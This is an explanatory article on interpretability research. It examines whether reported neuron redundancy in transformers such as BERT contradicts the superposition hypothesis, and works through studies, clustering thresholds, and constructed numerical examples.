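# Neuron Redundancy and the Superposition Hypothesis: Whether and How They Fit Together

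## What do redundancy and superposition mean, and why do they seem to conflict?

A layer of a trained neural network is redundant when the same information is available from more than one of its neurons, so some neurons can be removed without losing that information. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Researchers have reported both in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. These findings seem to conflict because one suggests that networks have more neurons than they need and the other suggests that they have too few.

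### Transformers, features and the tools for finding them

A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each entry of the vector is a residual-stream coordinate.

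Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies an activation function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the longer vector, together with the activation function applied to it, is one of the MLP's neurons.

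Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They lean towards defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Features are sparse when each is absent from most inputs, so that few are active together. Many features of text seem to be very sparse. For example, a language model can store information about minor public figures whose names appear less than once in a million tokens.

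To find out whether a layer carries a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation, in which they replace a component's output during a run with zero, its mean or its value on another input, and see what changes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. With probes, they found single neurons that fire almost only on French text. Zeroing one such neuron raised the loss (the prediction error) on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Unlike ablation, pruning permanently removes weights, neurons or whole layers, with or without further training.

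A neuron that can be removed without harm is not necessarily redundant. If its outgoing weights are all zero, deleting it changes nothing, even if its activity resembles no other neuron's. Conversely, if two neurons always give the same output, deleting one may well change the network's output, because later layers lose part of their input. Adding the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to its twin's prevents this. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, reserves "redundant" for neurons that can be removed by rearranging the weights, and calls those that can simply be ablated "prunable". *Frivolous Units* (2019) constructs networks that have more of one kind without having more of the other. A harmless ablation therefore doesn't show whether the neuron had a copy elsewhere or had no effect to begin with.

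### The two claims and the case for a contradiction

The best-known figure for redundancy comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* by Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020). They grouped the "neurons" of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, by how closely their activity rose and fell together, kept one at random from each group, and trained classifiers on what remained. Removing 85% of the neurons, which left about 1,500 of 9,984, did not lower average accuracy across their language tasks. They removed the neurons only from the classifiers' input, and left BERT itself intact. They also describe task-specific redundancy, in which a neuron counts as redundant if it is irrelevant to a given task, even if no other neuron duplicates it.

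According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five. Superposition causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features sharing its neurons. Sparsity limits interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. It is less certain whether large language models work this way, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis.

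Interference raises the loss, so training should produce it only where dimensions are scarce. But suppose that 85% of neurons repeat others, evenly across layers. A layer of 768 neurons would then need only about 115 of them, and the other 653 could represent features that now have to share dimensions. This would reduce interference without losing information, so it is unclear why training would instead fill most of a crowded layer with repetition.

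Coding theory makes the objection more precise. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer as a noisy channel. Redundancy protects the message when some neurons fail, but it reduces how much distinct information the layer can carry. At a fixed width, copies therefore leave less room for additional features. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain what the network gains from the copies, or deny that the 85% are copies.

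### Neurons per feature, features per neuron

Some of the contradiction comes from running two quantities together. Redundancy concerns how many neurons carry each feature. Superposition concerns how many features the layer holds for each neuron it has. Let a layer have N neurons and F features, let each feature involve r neurons on average, and let each neuron take part in p features on average. Counting the links between features and neurons from either side gives the same total:

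F × r = N × p

If a layer spreads each of 400 features over 5 of its 100 neurons, there are 2,000 links between features and neurons, or 20 per neuron. The layer has four times as many features as neurons, so r, the number of neurons per feature, does not have to fall when F/N rises. If r stays the same, p, the number of features per neuron, rises, and so does the risk of interference. Whether the features can still be read out depends on the geometry of their directions, which these counts do not determine.

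The same equation shows how superposition differs from polysemanticity, which people often confuse with it. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so p is above one. Since p equals r × F/N, it rises when features outnumber neurons, but also when each feature is spread over more neurons. For example, if 100 neurons represent 50 features and each feature is spread over 10 neurons, the average neuron takes part in 5 features, even though there are two neurons for every feature.

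*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of polysemantic neurons in a layer without superposition. If two neurons each represent one feature and the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back recovers everything. The layer is not redundant either, even though each feature affects both neurons. Up to scale, one neuron now holds the sum of the two features and the other holds their difference, so losing either neuron loses information. The sum alone does not show which feature is active, and the difference alone is zero both when the features are equally active and when neither is active.

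Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows using the pigeonhole principle. But polysemantic neurons may also come from a rotation, or from redundancy itself, when a network spreads each feature across many neurons to protect against noise. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to decide between the claims at issue here.

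The four combinations of the two quantities all have examples:

| | No more features than neurons | More features than neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Each feature on one neuron** | A dedicated neuron, such as the French-text neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found | One unit stores the first feature minus the second: a positive value means the first, a negative value the second (Shi and colleagues) |
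| **Each feature on several neurons** | Duplicates: a widened network in which half the units repeat the other half (*Frivolous Units*) | Three neurons that together pick out the phrase "social security", while each also fires on many unrelated phrases (Gurnee and colleagues) |

The unit in the top right fails only when both features are active. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000.

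The two examples from real language models fit their cells less closely than the constructed ones. Gurnee and colleagues studied individual neurons and did not count the features in a layer, so the French neuron is an example of a dedicated neuron but not evidence that its layer has room for every feature. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the "social security" neurons as superposition in a real model. Shi and colleagues accept the example but point out that the study did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

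In the bottom row, each of the three "social security" neurons is ambiguous alone, and only their sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. A feature can therefore involve several neurons and need all of them, whereas redundancy requires that the remaining neurons still be enough after some are removed.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

Dalvi and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues also count different objects. For Dalvi and colleagues, a neuron is one entry of a layer's output vector. BERT's base version has 13 such vectors (the initial embedding and twelve layers) of 768 entries each, which gives the 9,984. These are residual-stream coordinates and don't include the hidden units of BERT's MLPs. This usage was normal in their field. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi apply "neuron" to any single output dimension of any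 component and mention that other authors call the same thing a "feature", which adds to the confusion.

Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture makes special. An MLP's hidden layer has one because the activation function acts on each entry separately, so rotating the vector before the ReLU changes what the network computes. This makes features more likely to align with single neurons, though they often do not. The residual stream is their example of a space without a privileged basis. Components read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and apply the reverse rotation inside the matrices that read it, which would change the coordinates but not the network's behavior.

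Any measure of redundancy that compares coordinates depends partly on the choice of axes. Suppose two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, have standard deviations 3 and 1, and each is stored on its own coordinate. Their correlation is zero. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates hold (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Each now has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. A method that groups coordinates by correlation would keep this pair separate before the rotation and merge it afterward, although the information has not changed. The number of dimensions is two in both cases. Superposition is a claim about that number, so it makes sense in the residual stream as well as in an MLP.

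In practice the axes of the residual stream are less arbitrary than this argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates do have a special role in trained transformers. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, reporting that small language models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam did not show the effect. The special coordinates can matter a great deal. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a very small number of outlier coordinates throughout a model cut performance by up to 44 points. So the coordinates behind the 85% are neither neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense nor interchangeable,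 and a separate test is needed to show whether a result about them also holds for MLP neurons.

### Candidate explanations

If the spare neurons are real copies, dropout is the obvious possible cause. It switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a feature represented by only one neuron keeps disappearing during training. Sajjad and colleagues attribute redundancy to training choices of this kind.

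Self-repair can make neurons look redundant when they are not. When a researcher ablates one component, later components sometimes change their output, which partly offsets the loss. The measured damage is then smaller than the component's contribution in an intact network.

If each feature is spread over many neurons that also represent other features, losing a few neurons adds a little noise to many features but may not destroy any of them, even without copies or repair.

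Finally, many of the removable neurons may carry features that the chosen tasks don't require. Dalvi and colleagues used eleven language tasks, which can test only a small part of what a model has learned. A neuron that matters for one sentence in a million would appear removable in all eleven.

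## What did the redundancy studies measure?

The 85% figure for BERT comes from a clustering experiment. Dalvi and colleagues ran BERT and XLNet, another transformer language model of similar size, over text and recorded the value of every residual-stream coordinate at every word. Over 13 layers, this gave 9,984 lists of numbers per model. They computed the correlation between every pair of lists and turned it into a distance:

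distance = 1 − |correlation|

Two coordinates have distance 0 if they rise and fall together or move in exact opposition, and distance 1 if they are unrelated. The clustering starts with each coordinate in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than a chosen threshold. Dalvi and colleagues then compared linear classifiers trained on one random coordinate from each group with classifiers trained on all the coordinates.

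At a threshold of 0.7, an average of 1,488 BERT coordinates remained, and mean accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set. The reported reduction for XLNet is 92%, but that figure averages only the four word-level tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging. Over all eleven tasks, XLNet keeps about 1,510 coordinates, a reduction of 85%, the same as BERT's. On the word-level tasks alone, BERT's reduction is also 92%.

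A distance of 0.7 is a correlation of 0.3, at which one coordinate accounts for only 9% of the variance of the other. The threshold applies to the average distance between two groups, so some pairs inside a group can be correlated even more weakly, and members of a group need not be copies of each other. Preserved accuracy doesn't show that the differences between members were unimportant, because for some tasks accuracy survives even when the groups are almost arbitrary. At a threshold of 0.9, where the average correlation need only be 0.1, the classifier scored 95.6% on part-of-speech tagging with the 443 remaining coordinates and 95.7% with all of them, which shows that tagging needs few coordinates.

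Removing coordinates sometimes raised accuracy. On CCG supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,272 grammatical categories, accuracy rose from 89.8% with all coordinates to 91.6% with 792. Removing inputs cannot add information, so the smaller classifier must have trained better. Easier training can therefore offset a loss of information and leave accuracy unchanged.

### Copies across layers

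Dalvi and colleagues also found that, at a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of groups had all their members in the same layer or in adjacent layers. The residual stream alone would produce groups that span adjacent layers, because coordinate 17 after layer 5 is coordinate 17 after layer 4 plus whatever layer 5 added.

Suppose a coordinate starts with variance 1 and each layer adds an independent amount with variance 0.25, ignoring the rescaling that BERT applies after each addition. After *k* layers, the coordinate's correlation with its starting value is 1/√(1 + 0.25*k*), which is 0.89 after one layer and 0.5 after twelve. All 13 readings of the coordinate would then fall into one group at the 0.7 threshold. If the same held for every coordinate, clustering would keep 768 of the 9,984 readings and remove the other 92%, even if no coordinate duplicated another in its own layer.

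On BERT's word-level tasks, about 790 coordinates remained at 0.7 and about 760 at 0.8, but the number fell sharply at 0.9. We would expect this pattern if values are carried forward, but it isn't proof, because Dalvi and colleagues examined what the groups contained only at 0.3.

The same paper reports a similar result from a simpler reduction, which keeps one layer whole and discards the other twelve. This removes 92% of the coordinates without clustering any within a layer. A classifier on BERT's layer 7 alone did better than the all-layer classifier on all four word-level tasks, including part-of-speech tagging (96.2% against 95.2%). On the seven sentence-level tasks, a classifier on layer 12 alone averaged 85.2%, against 85.5% for all layers, and most of the loss came from one task.

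The apparent contradiction with superposition depends on the assumption that the removable 85% of neurons are spread evenly across layers. The experiment doesn't support that assumption, and its result is compatible with layers that contain no duplicates.

However, some similarity between layers does not come from the residual stream. In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) compared the outputs of different MLPs before they were added to the stream. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. In GPT-2, a vision transformer and a translation model, they found runs of layers with highly similar MLP outputs, but no such pattern in the attention outputs. Some MLPs in these models do seem to duplicate each other's computation, but this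 too is repetition between layers.

### Small sets for narrow tasks

A second experiment produced much smaller numbers. For each task, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier on all coordinates, ranked the coordinates by the weights it gave them, and looked for the fewest top-ranked coordinates that kept 97% of full accuracy. BERT needed 290 for part-of-speech tagging, 750 for chunking (dividing sentences into phrases), and only 10 for QQP (deciding whether two Quora questions have the same meaning).

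These lists depend on the task at least as much as on the network. Part-of-speech tagging uses 44 tags, so the right answer conveys at most 5.5 bits per word, and a QQP answer conveys at most one bit per pair of questions. Anything else BERT represents can be removed without affecting the score, so these lists measure only task-specific redundancy. The number of labels is only a rough guide to how many coordinates a task needs. Supertagging has 1,272 labels and needed 330 coordinates, fewer than chunking, which has 22 labels.

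Another, more specific explanation for the QQP figure is that, for sentence-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues took the activations from a copy of BERT that they had already fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, show how much difference fine-tuning makes. They fine-tuned BERT on QQP, then blanked all but two of the 768 coordinates in the last layer without retraining the classifier. With the best pair they found, accuracy was 89.0%, against 90.1% with all coordinates. The best of just 75 random sets of three coordinates reached 87.5%, so good subsets were also easy to find. But when they froze the pretrained layers and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy was 73.5%, even with all coordinates.

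The last layer of a fine-tuned BERT is redundant in the strict sense because the same answer is available from many coordinates, and a fixed classifier can read it from two of them. This redundancy comes from fine-tuning, which trains the whole network to answer one question. Pretrained BERT is a different case because it has to predict missing words in any kind of text.

### Random subsets of one layer

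Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) avoided two of these problems in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They studied single layers, so the residual stream could not supply copies from other layers, and they chose neurons at random instead of selecting the best. They took image classifiers trained on the ImageNet dataset, kept a random share of the neurons in the last layer before the output, and trained a linear probe on them to classify images from other datasets. ResNet50, a convolutional network, has 2,048 neurons in that layer. A random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy hardly varied between five random draws, so the result did not depend on which neurons were drawn.

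They also measured what share of the layer one can drop at random and still keep 90% of its accuracy:

| Image set | Classes | ResNet50 (2,048 neurons) | VGG16 (4,096 neurons) | ViT-S/16 (384 residual-stream coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The ResNet50 column describes the same neurons in the same network. About 200 of them are enough to keep 90% of accuracy on CIFAR10, but Flowers requires about 1,640. Each task therefore gives only an upper limit on how much of the layer is dispensable in general. At most 20% of the layer can be dropped while keeping that level of accuracy on all four image sets, and a more demanding fifth set might lower that further. Nanda and colleagues also found that the losses fall mainly on a few classes, so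 average accuracy hides some of the damage.

Redundancy also depends on layer width. In versions of ResNet50 trained with a narrower last layer, a smaller share of that layer's neurons could be removed. When the layer had only eight neurons, the probe needed more than 90% of them to come close to full accuracy. Redundancy seems to appear where a layer has spare capacity, as one would expect if copies compete with other features for space. Changing the strength of dropout made almost no difference to redundancy.

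Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) describe the clearest case of real copies in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They progressively widened the last hidden layer of convolutional networks. Above a critical width, the neurons split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise, and the number of groups grows in proportion to the width. This happened only when the researchers regularized training (constrained it to prevent overfitting) and the network made no errors on its training data. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 account of the experiment, reports that a network trained on CIFAR10 met the second condition at widths above about 350 neurons. A network that already sorts every training image correctly into one of only ten classes has little use for additional features.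 Language models never reach that point, because no model can predict every next word of a text, so the result may not carry over to them.

To investigate why almost any subset of neurons would be enough, Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Once a random subset contained more than about 20% of the layer, a probe on it did about as well as a probe on the same number of leading principal components. They conclude that a random subset of *k* neurons captures roughly as much of the variance as any *k* dimensions can. A layer could give this result without containing copies of neurons if it spread each feature over many shared neurons.

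### What correlation and variance miss

Variance is a poor guide to how many features a direction carries, because rare features contribute so little to it. In a constructed example, not taken from any of these studies, neurons A and B both carry a shared signal with variance 1. Each neuron also responds to 50 private features that the other ignores. Each private feature is active on one input in 10,000, independently of everything else, and adds 3 to its neuron's activation when it is active.

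One private feature adds a variance of about 3² × 0.0001 = 0.0009, so 50 of them add 0.045. The correlation between the neurons is then:

1 / (1 + 0.045) ≈ 0.96

By any of the thresholds above, A and B are near-duplicates. Yet deleting B removes the pair's only record of 50 features. It also makes A's private features harder to read. With both neurons present, A − B is zero unless a private feature is active. With A alone, the extra 3 is mixed with a shared signal that itself varies with a standard deviation of 1. (If all 50 features add exactly 3, the pair shows only that one of them is active. Giving each a slightly different size would let a readout tell them apart and would barely change the correlation.)

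Using principal components doesn't avoid this problem. The leading component of this pair is proportional to A + B and holds 98% of the variance. The other is proportional to A − B and holds only 2%, but it shows the private features cleanly. Someone who kept only the leading component would discard the second one and still report almost no loss of variance.

The usual tests would not detect the deletion either. At least one of B's private features is active on about 0.5% of inputs, so even a probe that failed on all of those inputs would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. In the 44,000 words of text that Dalvi and colleagues used to analyze general redundancy, each private feature would occur about four times. With these frequencies and sizes, each neuron could carry about 2,600 private features, rather than 50, before the correlation fell below 0.3 and the 0.7 threshold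 stopped grouping the pair.

The example shows that two neurons can be highly correlated even if each also carries many features of its own, so correlations alone can't count against superposition. It doesn't show that real neurons look like this. The "independent noise" that distinguishes the neurons in Doimo and colleagues' groups could also include private features, because private features that are independent of each other would look just like noise. However, a network with only ten classes to learn is unlikely to have many of them.

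Pairwise correlation can also miss real redundancy. Suppose sixteen neurons carry independent signals of equal variance, and a seventeenth carries their average. The seventeenth has a correlation of only 0.25 with each of the others, so it would count as distinct under a threshold of 0.7. But any one of the seventeen is redundant, because one can compute it exactly from the other sixteen.

Correlation remains popular because it takes little compute. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), a study of the MLPs of large language models, scores the redundancy of two hidden units as −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between their estimated contributions to the loss. This is exactly the information two quantities share if they are jointly normal. The paper doesn't assume that they are, and uses the formula only to rank pairs. A rare feature is far from normally distributed, since it is zero on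 almost every input. The score also ignores negative correlations. Dalvi and colleagues treated them like positive ones, which makes sense for their purpose because a retrained classifier can flip a sign, unlike the later layers of an unchanged network.

Other measures of similarity have a related problem. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores neurons as redundant when they respond to similar concepts, but warns that these neurons may still have different functions. Its example is one neuron for a zebra's stripes and another for a striped boarfish's, in a model that has to tell the animals apart.

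### Recent measurements on language models

Studies of text embeddings, the vectors that a model outputs to represent a passage, find the same dependence on the task. These studies remove coordinates of the output vector, not MLP neurons. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six encoders on 26 tasks and found that deleting up to half of the coordinates at random lowered performance by less than 10%. It reports a similar result for truncating the vectors from which language models predict the next token.

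Some tasks tolerate the loss of far more coordinates than others. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two models, one of them gte-Qwen2, clustered texts almost as well with 8 coordinates, or 0.2% of the original number. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that gte-Qwen2 got worse at retrieval even with 1,024 coordinates, while its scores for classification, clustering and sentence similarity stayed nearly flat down to 256. Retrieval is more sensitive because finding the right document in a large collection depends on fine differences between texts as well as the broad ones that are enough for clustering.

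In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) applied the correlation measure to actual MLP neurons. They recorded activations in the first, middle and last blocks of two models on a set of yes-or-no questions, then counted the pairs of neurons with a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.8 in magnitude. Llama-2-7B had 21,644 such pairs and Phi-2, a smaller model, had 907,352.

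Each Llama block has 11,008 neurons, which makes about 182 million possible pairs within the three blocks. Only one pair in 8,400 is highly correlated, but that still gives the average neuron 1.3 highly correlated partners. The total doesn't show how these partners are distributed. The pairs could all come from a single set of about 210 neurons that are highly correlated with each other, or they could be spread out so that most neurons have one or two partners. For Phi-2, a single set of about 1,350 neurons could account for every pair. Correlation also ignores scale, so neurons that hardly respond to anything can count as redundant. In Phi-2's first block, 21.5% of neurons had activations that always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

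The most direct evidence comes from removing neurons and measuring how the output changes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of MLP neurons that together support a behavior. One group of six raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers switched off all other MLP neurons in the six layers involved, except four that matter for a large share of all text, and then removed every possible combination of the six. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities for the next word stay the same and grows as they change.

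With all six neurons in place, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even for the neuron that produced most of the group's effect when kept alone. Removing that neuron and one other raised it to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. So the model can lose any one of these neurons with little effect, but not the whole group. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

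The six "an" neurons are each in a different layer, between layers 2 and 14. Like the groups in BERT, they show redundancy across depth, but they don't show whether neurons within a single layer are redundant. Choosing a word after "an" is also a very common task, and Shilov and colleagues note that their method finds frequent behaviors more easily. Rare features, which superposition is supposed to make room for, are the least likely to show up in such a search.

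## How can one layer be redundant and superposed at once?

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons and still lose some neurons without losing any of the features. Sparsity makes both possible because, when only a few features are active at a time, the layer produces only a small share of its possible activation patterns. The unused patterns leave room to tell the features apart after some neurons are gone.

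### The toy model and its geometry

The small network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition turns n feature values, f, into d numbers, x, and then tries to recover them:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, so x is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of x with that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the features' squared errors, each weighted by that feature's importance. The d numbers in x have no activation function, so they are strictly dimensions, not neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

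Representing an extra feature lowers the loss because the network can recover it, but any overlap between its direction and the others causes interference. Without the ReLU, once features outnumber dimensions, this interference always raises the loss at least as much as representing the extra feature lowers it, so the linear model represents only the d most important features. The ReLU makes part of the interference harmless. If one feature is active and another's direction points away from it, the second feature's readout is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value when the second feature is inactive.

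In the smallest example, one unit stores the first feature minus the second, so their directions are +1 and −1. If each feature is active, with value 1, on 1% of inputs, the average squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a unit that stores only one of them. Shi and colleagues calculate that storing both features gives a lower error whenever each is active on less than half of inputs. They also show that no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

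In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network represents four features at moderate sparsity, as two such opposite pairs. Once it represents all five, their directions form a pentagon. Suppose the directions have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1. Before the bias, that feature's readout is 1, its two neighbors' readouts are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbors' readouts to zero too, but lowers the correct readout to 0.69.

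The pentagon is superposed but not redundant. Removing one of its two dimensions leaves a single number, which can't identify which of the five features is active if their strengths vary. A wider toy model uses its extra dimensions to learn more features rather than to copy existing ones. In an experiment with 400 features, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Any redundancy in a superposed layer must therefore come from something other than duplicate neurons, at least under this kind of training.

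Wide layers have much more room than the pentagon suggests. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036.

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate of how many dimensions are enough. If at most k of n features are active, a decoder can recover all of them exactly from m measurements when m is of the order of

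k log(n/k)

This holds for suitable matrices W, including most random ones, if the decoder knows W and searches for a sparse set of features that produces x. For 10,000 features with five active, the formula gives 38, times a constant. A layer of 768 neurons would then have about 13 features per neuron and, leaving out the constant, about 20 times as many neurons as the formula gives.

Counting patterns leads to a similar conclusion. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five features from 10,000, so identifying the active five takes about 60 bits. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 768 neurons could carry 768 bits.

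### Six features in four neurons

Superposition doesn't require a maximally dense code, which is the only kind that rules out redundancy. In such a code, every possible pattern has its own meaning, so every neuron is necessary for every input. For example, four on/off neurons have 16 patterns, which can stand for 16 items. Deleting any neuron merges these patterns into eight pairs, so every item becomes ambiguous.

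A small constructed example, not taken from any paper, makes the difference concrete. Four neurons hold six features, one for each pair of neurons. Features are either on or off, and an active feature adds 1 to both neurons of its pair. The readout for the feature on neurons i and j is

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1)

If only that feature is active, the readout is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A feature that shares one neuron with it reads 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the feature on the opposite pair reads ReLU(−1) = 0. The code therefore works perfectly as long as no more than one feature is active. The table gives the activations in each case:

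| Active feature | All four neurons | Without neuron 4 | Without neurons 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2 | 1100 | 110 | 11 |
| 1,3 | 1010 | 101 | 10 |
| 1,4 | 1001 | 100 | 10 |
| 2,3 | 0110 | 011 | 01 |
| 2,4 | 0101 | 010 | 01 |
| 3,4 | 0011 | 001 | 00 |
| None | 0000 | 000 | 00 |

Without neuron 4, all seven patterns are still different, so the remaining neurons still identify every feature. A retrained probe can read feature 1,4 with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 for the pattern 100 and 0 for all the others. Similar formulas work for 2,4 and 3,4. But the original readouts for these three features need neuron 4 to reach their thresholds, so they now stay at zero, and a network that is otherwise unchanged loses half its features.

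Deleting neuron 3 as well destroys information that no readout can restore. Feature pairs 1,3 and 1,4 now produce the same pattern, as do 2,3 and 2,4, and the pair 3,4 produces the same pattern as an input with no active features. The code must distinguish seven cases. Four on/off neurons can form 16 patterns and three can form eight, so there were still enough after the first deletion, but two neurons can form only four, which is too few.

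The redundancy also depends on sparsity. If feature 1,4 and feature 2,4 are active together, the intact layer's activations are 1, 1, 0 and 2. Without neuron 4 they are 1, 1 and 0, the same as for feature 1,2 alone. So neuron 4 is redundant for inputs with one active feature but useful for some inputs with two. Removing it makes each of three pairs of features look like a single feature. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, these pairs occur on about three inputs in 10,000, so they would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary data.

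The layer is superposed and, for most inputs, redundant, but even the intact code is ambiguous for a few inputs. Activating features 1,2 and 3,4 together sets all four neurons to 1, as does activating 1,3 with 2,4 or 1,4 with 2,3. No decoder can distinguish these three cases, and the original readouts show all six features as active.

Correlations would be a misleading measure of the slack in this code. If exactly one feature is active on each input, and all features are active equally often, every pair of neurons has a correlation of −1/3. The clustering used on BERT, with its threshold of 0.7, would group all four neurons together and keep only one. From that neuron alone, one can tell only whether the active feature is among the three that use it.

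### A layer of 768 neurons

The next example is also constructed, but closer in size to a real layer. It has d neurons, and each feature has a random direction whose entries are all either +1/√d or −1/√d, so every feature involves every neuron and every direction has length 1. A feature has strength 1 when active and 0 when inactive, and there is no added noise. The readout of a feature from m of the d neurons is the sum of each kept neuron's activation times the feature's entry for that neuron.

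Suppose the feature is active and so are k others. Each of the m neurons contributes (1/√d)² = 1/d to the signal, which makes m/d in total. Each of the other active features contributes m terms of +1/d or −1/d. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √m/d. For k independent features, the standard deviation is √(km)/d. Dividing the signal by this noise gives

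(m/d) ÷ (√(km)/d) = √(m/k)

With 768 neurons and five other active features, the ratio is 12.4. With a random fifth of the neurons (154), it is 5.5. Removing 80% of the neurons therefore reduces the ratio by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2.

The total number of features does not appear in the formula, but it determines how large the ratio has to be. Suppose a readout counts a feature as present when it exceeds half the signal, and treat the noise as normally distributed. The number of absent features that it wrongly reports per input is then:

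| Neurons kept | Signal over noise | False detections among 45 features | False detections among 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12.4 | practically 0 | 0.000003 |
| 384 | 8.8 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 154 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 77 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 250 |

Removing 80% of the neurons barely affects a task with 45 labels, about as many as in part-of-speech tagging. If exactly one label applies to each word and the classifier picks the label with the highest readout, it mislabels only about 0.4% of words. But reading all 10,000 features from the remaining 154 neurons would produce about 28 false positives along with the few features that are present. An experimenter who tests only the 45 labels would conclude that most of the layer is dispensable.

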